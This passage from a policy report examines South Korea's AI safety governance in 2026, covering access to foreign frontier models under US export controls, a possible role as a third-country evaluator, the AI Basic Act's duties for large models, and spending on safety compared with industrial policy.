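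Voluntary access can work, as it does in Britain. Developers give the UK institute their latest models before release, and in October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to ZDNet Korea. The UK institute has been evaluating frontier models since November 2023, so developers get experienced testers in return. Korea has less to offer, though its Korean-language data and expertise are useful to companies that want Korean customers. A law could require testing before a model is sold in Korea, but developers might then launch there late or not at all.

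Korea's access to a foreign AI model may depend on the developer's government as well as the developer. In spring 2026 Korea was trying to join Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in software. Digital Today reported in May that White House opposition to expanding the project was one of the obstacles. The AISI attended the talks with Anthropic, but the public body that gained access was the Korea Internet & Security Agency, Reuters reported on 3 June. Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom reportedly gained access too.

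About ten days later the US government imposed export controls on the model. The Korean participants had not yet put it to practical use, according to SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*. By the end of June the controls also covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Seoul's efforts to obtain the latest models had produced no clear results, as Ko (2026) reported in *US tightens AI export controls, extending restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*. In August Ha Jung-woo, who had just returned as vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, warned that such controls could come back at any time, according to Nam (2026) in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. He concluded that Korea must keep building its own AI.

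A company or a foreign government might allow access to a model for cyber defence but refuse it for safety evaluation. Glasswing's members use Mythos to defend their own systems, and Financial News' *OpenAI, as a Korean partner, helps build cybersecurity systems* (2026) describes a similar offer of security-focused models to Korea in May. Safety evaluators need to attack the model itself, often with some safeguards switched off, and to publish their findings or at least report them to the government. The episode shows that access for either purpose depends on the US government as well as the developer, so Kim is right to treat it as partly a diplomatic problem.

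### Korea as a third-country evaluator

More ambitiously, Kim told ZDNet Korea that Korea intended to volunteer if the US and China came to need evaluation by a third country. The two lead the development of frontier models, and neither is likely to let the other inspect its most important systems. In September 2026, before a summit between their presidents, the US proposed that they notify each other of serious AI accidents, and China had not yet given a clear answer. Even if they agreed, each would have to decide whether to believe the other's reports.

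Kim thinks an international control system like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may eventually develop for AI. Under that treaty, international inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not making them. He wants Korea to help decide on any sanctions in such a system and not to be a target of them. In August he told the British, who coordinate the network of AI safety institutes, that Korea would take an active part if the institutes evaluated models together. OpenAI proposed in September that the institutes use their network to share results and develop common standards.

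Kim called third-country evaluation a premature scenario and "only a hope", and said Korea would first need frontier AI technology and the ability to evaluate it. ZDNet Korea pointed out in October that other countries would also have to trust Korea's results.

Evaluation ability is necessary, but the AISI is still too small to have enough of it. The need for frontier technology is less certain. When Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair, named Britain as the best country to lead on international safety standards, he cited its specialist institute and its good relations with the US government. Neither depends on Britain building the best models. But ZDNet Korea reported in September that the companies with frontier models were increasingly designing the evaluation methods and standards themselves, so countries without such companies may have less say.

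Trust would probably be the hardest condition to meet. Korea is an American ally, and China might doubt that it would keep Chinese secrets from Washington. The US might object for the opposite reason. Nam (2026), in *Korea urged to engage with both US, China on AI*, reports that Kim Sung-han, a former national security adviser, said at a Korea Times discussion in October that Seoul should consult Washington on how far it could cooperate with China without violating US export controls. He was talking about AI in general, but inspecting a frontier model would fall within the sensitive area he had in mind.

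There is also less need for a third country to act as an intermediary when developers publish their models' weights. The American institute tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 without one. An intermediary would be most useful for closed models and systems a government keeps to itself, which are also the hardest to gain access to. A shared evaluation by several institutes looks more realistic than a Korean one, since no single country would have to win the trust of both sides. It would still need the cooperation of China, which is outside the network.

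### What survived of the Seoul Summit

The network is the summit's most durable result. Yoon said in his opening speech (2024) that Korea's planned institute would be "a node of the global network", and the AISI has become one. The company commitments are harder to judge. Naver kept its promise of a safety framework, but its 2026 revision gives less weight to model capabilities, which the commitments' thresholds largely depend on.

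The later summits moved further from safety. The Paris summit in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the India summit a year later was called the AI Impact Summit. Korea signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the US and the UK declined to sign. Korea signed before Lee took office, so the decision is not evidence of his priorities. Yoon had already told leaders at the Seoul summit that he wanted to widen the discussion beyond safety. For Korea, the clearest safety result of the India summit was the meeting with Amodei that led to the Anthropic agreement.

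Lee's own AI diplomacy has covered both security and growth. In September 2025, when Korea held the UN Security Council presidency, he chaired the council's debate on AI and international peace and security. That autumn Korea hosted the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), who adopted an AI Initiative focused mainly on innovation, skills and investment in infrastructure. APEC exists to promote trade and growth, which partly explains this emphasis.

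The action plan from 국가인공지능전략위원회 is better evidence of what the government wants from diplomacy, because Korea wrote it alone. One of the plan's three main policy lines is to contribute to a "global AI basic society", Lee's term for a world in which everyone shares the benefits of AI. This is close to the inclusivity that the leaders endorsed in Seoul.

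## Did safety lose priority to industrial policy?

Korean civic groups accuse President Lee's government of promoting AI while neglecting the harm it can do. They are right that safety has a low priority. It gets well under 1% of the AI budget, and neither of the officials who took over AI policy in August 2026 made it a main aim. But much of this was already true before June 2025, and the government has since expanded some safety work.

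### The civic groups' charge

Soon after Lee took office, five civil society groups expressed concern in a joint statement about the new government's policy of prioritising AI promotion, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say*. In January 2026, 17 groups submitted comments on the draft action plan. They thought the draft stressed developing and using AI and did too little to address AI's risks, hold AI companies accountable, and protect data and individual rights, according to MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026).

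Lawyers for a Democratic Society, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the Digital Justice Network also met Ha Jung-woo to put their case, sometime between the National AI Strategy Committee's relaunch in September 2025 and his resignation in April 2026. According to DigitalToday, participants wanted the government to give social impact as much weight as technological progress, and warned that unequal access to AI could create a new social divide. They also agreed that the government should prepare AI ethics principles promptly.

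Ha replied that AI policy was a matter of "forming a social consensus" and hoped it would reflect the groups' experience. Lim Mun-yeong, then the committee's vice chair, said the core goal of AI policy was to guarantee citizens' basic rights. DigitalToday reported no promise from either man to change the AI Basic Act or the action plan. On 21 August 2026, the government published a set of ethics principles, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026). The preface acknowledges risks such as excessive dependence on AI and disinformation that threatens democratic decisions. But shared principles are much weaker than the company accountability the 17 groups wanted.

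The groups also mean something broader by safety than the AISI does. Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights argued in the interview *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* (January 2026) that the Act's biggest flaw is that it exempts the hospitals and companies that use AI. She wants rights for people affected by AI, such as patients whose scans it reads or job applicants it screens, but more evaluators at the AISI would do little to help them.

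Some of the press criticism is weaker evidence than it looks. 정 accused the government of an "AI first" outlook, but he was worried about the office's work on science, population and climate, not AI safety. 문 pointed out the dominance of former company staff, but it has been complete only since November 2026, so it cannot explain earlier decisions. Former executives may favour their old industry, but they may also know how developers test models. Ha, for example, had run Naver's safety research.

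### The government's case

Ha's main argument for Korean models is that export controls like those of June 2026 could return. He warned on 31 August, according to Nam, that countries with worse access to the leading models could become less capable than others. On this view a Korean model is partly a safety measure, because a country without capable AI will struggle to defend itself against attackers who have it. In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised a Korean cybersecurity model by the end of the year. Developers would make it by training existing Korean models on security data. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) cites analysts who said that a model to rival the world's best was much further off, because Korea lags in software, computing capacity and large-scale training.

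The presidential office also makes an economic case. Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, presented "AI for all", a plan to give the public free access to AI, as a way to secure AI sovereignty. According to *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”* (최, 2026), the state would take on the early risks and withdraw once the market could support itself.

These are good reasons to fund Korean models, but they do not explain why the government spends so little on testing them. Giving a model to the whole population makes testing more important, because one flaw could affect millions of people.

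Others reject the idea that safety and growth compete. An official from the science ministry, two company executives and two academics discussed this at a round table on 1 October 2026. The conclusion, according to the Electronic Times' *“한국, AI '모럴 리더십' 잡아야”* (2026), was that Korea should treat safety and trust as a selling point abroad, not just a matter of compliance. The argument is stronger for failures that customers notice, such as leaked data or false answers, than for a model that helps someone plan an attack, because the harm from an attack falls on people who never bought the product.

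### Critics who want faster growth

Other critics think the government regulates too much. Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, praised the AI Basic Act's industrial provisions but warned that its regulation could undermine them. In *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025), they argued that the Act's labelling rules, reporting duties and computing-power thresholds add paperwork without making companies more accountable.

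Others think it has promoted AI too slowly. In August 2026, when the senior secretary's and vice chair's posts were both empty, *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* (박, 2026) reported fears in industry and universities that Korea was losing its drive to join the top three in AI. It also mentioned difficulties with policy and with projects abroad.

The two sets of critics contradict each other less than they seem to, because a duty can be both burdensome and useless, for example if a company has to write long reports that nobody acts on. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, titled his opinion piece on a draft of the Act's enforcement decree *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. He and the think tank want different laws, but both doubt that this one holds companies to account.

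### Money

In his November 2025 budget speech to the National Assembly, President Lee proposed 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, more than three times the 3.3 trillion won of 2025. The AISI's budget of 8.9 billion won is about 0.09% of the proposed total. The wider budget for AI safety and trust, about 20 billion won in 2026, is about 0.2%.

A low share does not prove neglect, because chips and data centres cost far more than evaluators. But the government could greatly increase the institute's computing power while taking very little from the growth programme. Under the action plan, the science ministry is to obtain at least 50,000 advanced graphics processors by the end of 2028. If the institute's five servers hold eight processors each, it has 40, and one per cent of the planned purchase would add at least 500.

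Safety has probably lost priority to industrial policy since June 2025. Total spending tripled in a year, and it is hard to believe that safety spending kept pace when the institute has only six technical evaluators. Safety funding may not have fallen in absolute terms, and it would grow under the proposed 36% rise for safety and trust in 2027. Safety's share was already low before Lee took office, but the gap has very likely widened under him.

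### Law

The Act's strictest safety duties are in Article 32, which the Assembly passed under Yoon. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. The duties apply only if AI meets three conditions:

- Its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in total.
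- It uses the most advanced technology.
- It could seriously and widely affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

The first condition alone excludes most models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. The duties therefore apply to only a few very large models, probably most of them foreign.

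In August 2026 the science ministry was consulting on a draft notice with detailed rules for these duties. Under the draft, a company would have to report an accident within 24 hours of learning of it. It would have seven days from that first report to describe its initial response, and 15 days to explain the cause, the damage and how it would prevent a repeat.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry to wait until it had finished reviewing the Act. BSA argued that the deadlines were too short and that terms such as "substantial modification" were undefined. It also found a flaw in how the draft assigns responsibility. If a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a customer adapts it with another 0.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the customer crosses the threshold and could take on every duty, leaving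 the developer with none. Those duties include assessing the original training, about which the customer may know very little.

But the draft is also evidence that the government has not simply abandoned safety, since Lee's science ministry was proposing a stricter deadline for first incident reports than the EU's or California's. By BSA's account, the EU usually allows 15 days to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system, with shorter limits for the worst cases. California also allows 15 days, and requires a report within 24 hours only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

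The National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) was less keen on regulation. In its action plan, it admits that it first considered postponing the Act because it found some of the rules unclear, unfair or hard to carry out. It settled for revising them later because of practical constraints, such as the need to negotiate with the Assembly. This is some of the clearest evidence for the critics, since a body chaired by the president would have preferred to delay the whole Act, including its safety duties. The science ministry also promised companies a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Industry had asked for more. In February 2025, before Lee's election, the head of the Korea Internet Corporations Association spoke at a hearing that Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* covered under a headline calling for two to three years.

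The law favoured industry before the Lee government took office. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) described it as combining the European emphasis on rights with the American emphasis on industry, while leaning towards industry. Civic groups were already asking for wider coverage of high-impact systems and more safeguards in April 2025, according to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025).

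Members of the Assembly are now proposing various changes to the Act. Apart from the bills on dangerous models and AI agents, 안 described one that would require security reviews before public bodies use AI. Two others would extend protection to children and to workers managed by AI. Three would ease or clarify the rules for companies, for example by exempting simple image edits from labelling. Because lawmakers proposed these bills, they are weak evidence of the government's priorities.

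The framework for AI legislation that the National AI Strategy Committee adopted on 6 November 2026 is better evidence of the government's priorities. The committee had counted 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. Under the framework, ministries should clarify existing rules for companies and avoid adding new duties. They should legislate quickly if AI misuse creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

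Waiting for a danger to become real is reasonable for deepfakes, where many smaller cases will give warning, but not for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first case might be the catastrophe. The framework is more forward-looking about industry, and allows separate laws where speed matters for competitiveness, as with AI data centres. Civic groups were due to hold a forum in Seoul called "Stop runaway AI" on the afternoon the committee adopted the framework. The Digital Justice Network (2026) invited people to help keep industry and policymakers from deciding AI's direction on their own.

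The Act suggests that safety had low priority from the start, more than that it lost priority later. The main duties on large models remain, and the ministry has been working out how to apply them. The main signs of retreat are the attempt to postpone the Act and the grace period on fines.

### Plans

The action plan has more on safety than its twelve headings suggest. The last of its 99 tasks is to give Korea a leading role in global AI safety governance. The committee wrote under this task that Korea must lead the world in controlling AI's risks as well as in developing the technology, and that success in safety would win international trust. Several safety and security tasks and two projects on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) have deadlines.

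| Task | Responsible body | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for advanced AI safety, including continuous evaluation throughout a model's life | Science ministry with the AISI | End of 2026 |
| Safety framework compatible with rules abroad | AISI | End of 2026 |
| National superintelligence institute | Science ministry | End of 2026 |
| System for checking AI security, and at least three scenarios for data centre failure and recovery | Cyber resilience task force | March 2027 |
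| Ten additions to the action plan to prepare for superintelligence | Superintelligence task force | June 2027 |

The first two deadlines are demanding for an institute as small as the AISI, which is also supposed to start a joint research initiative with its American, British and Japanese counterparts. The plan's description of the task sets no budget or staffing for this work.

The superintelligence institute shows the difference in ambition most clearly. Its job is to develop artificial general intelligence and other technology that could change the balance of power in AI. The committee wants to give it top researchers, funding, guaranteed independence and any new laws it needs. The AISI has no such independence, although a lawmaker from Lee's party has asked for it. The recommendation for the new institute does not mention safety, even though systems that powerful would clearly need outside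 testing.

The two task forces in the table are among seven that the committee approved on 6 November. The superintelligence task force reports directly to Ha. Its name refers to responding to superintelligence, so it may take up loss of control and misuse, but what it has to produce is a list of tasks. The task force on Korean AI models and chips has to test at least ten model-chip combinations, build three services and deploy them in at least five places. The cyber resilience group has a more concrete job than the superintelligence group, but it deals with security and breakdowns, which are only part of AI safety.

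None of this shows that the government dropped earlier safety plans. Task 99 explicitly builds on the AISI and the international agreements that Lee inherited, and adds new work with dates. The plans give safety a lower priority than industry, though they somewhat expand safety work from a small base. Whether the science ministry and the AISI meet their end-of-December deadlines will be a better test of that priority than the plans' wording.

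### Attention

Besides arguing for Korean models, Ha used his first press conference as vice chair in August 2026 to call for a review of whether the national foundation model project was still on course. He also promised quick decisions and fewer obstacles for industry, such as slow approvals for data centres. A week later he spoke of making Korea an irreplaceable part of the global AI supply chain and improving services that citizens would notice, such as tax and complaints handling, according to 박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*. The committee's supporting aims included making Korea a trusted AI partner, which could include safety.

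Lee Hae-min's priorities were similar. In her statement on becoming senior secretary, which 정 quoted, she said she believed AI could raise Korea's national strength, and promised to lead industrial innovation and better public services. She mentioned citizens' safety, but as part of her past work in the Assembly. *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재* (박, 2026) reported that at her first meeting with the ministries' AI officers, on 2 October, she complained that good policies lose speed because ministries work separately. Several ministries share safety work, so better coordination could help it too, but she presented coordination as a way to solve problems for businesses and citizens.

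Safety probably gets less presidential attention than it did in May 2024, when Yoon opened an international summit on it. But that comparison favors Yoon, because any host would have talked about safety that week. Four months later, he launched his own AI committee with the same goal of joining the top three in AI. Bae, the minister now responsible for the AISI, also favored light regulation well before he joined the government. In September 2024, while still at LG, he told lawmakers that an AI law should set only minimal standards, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024).
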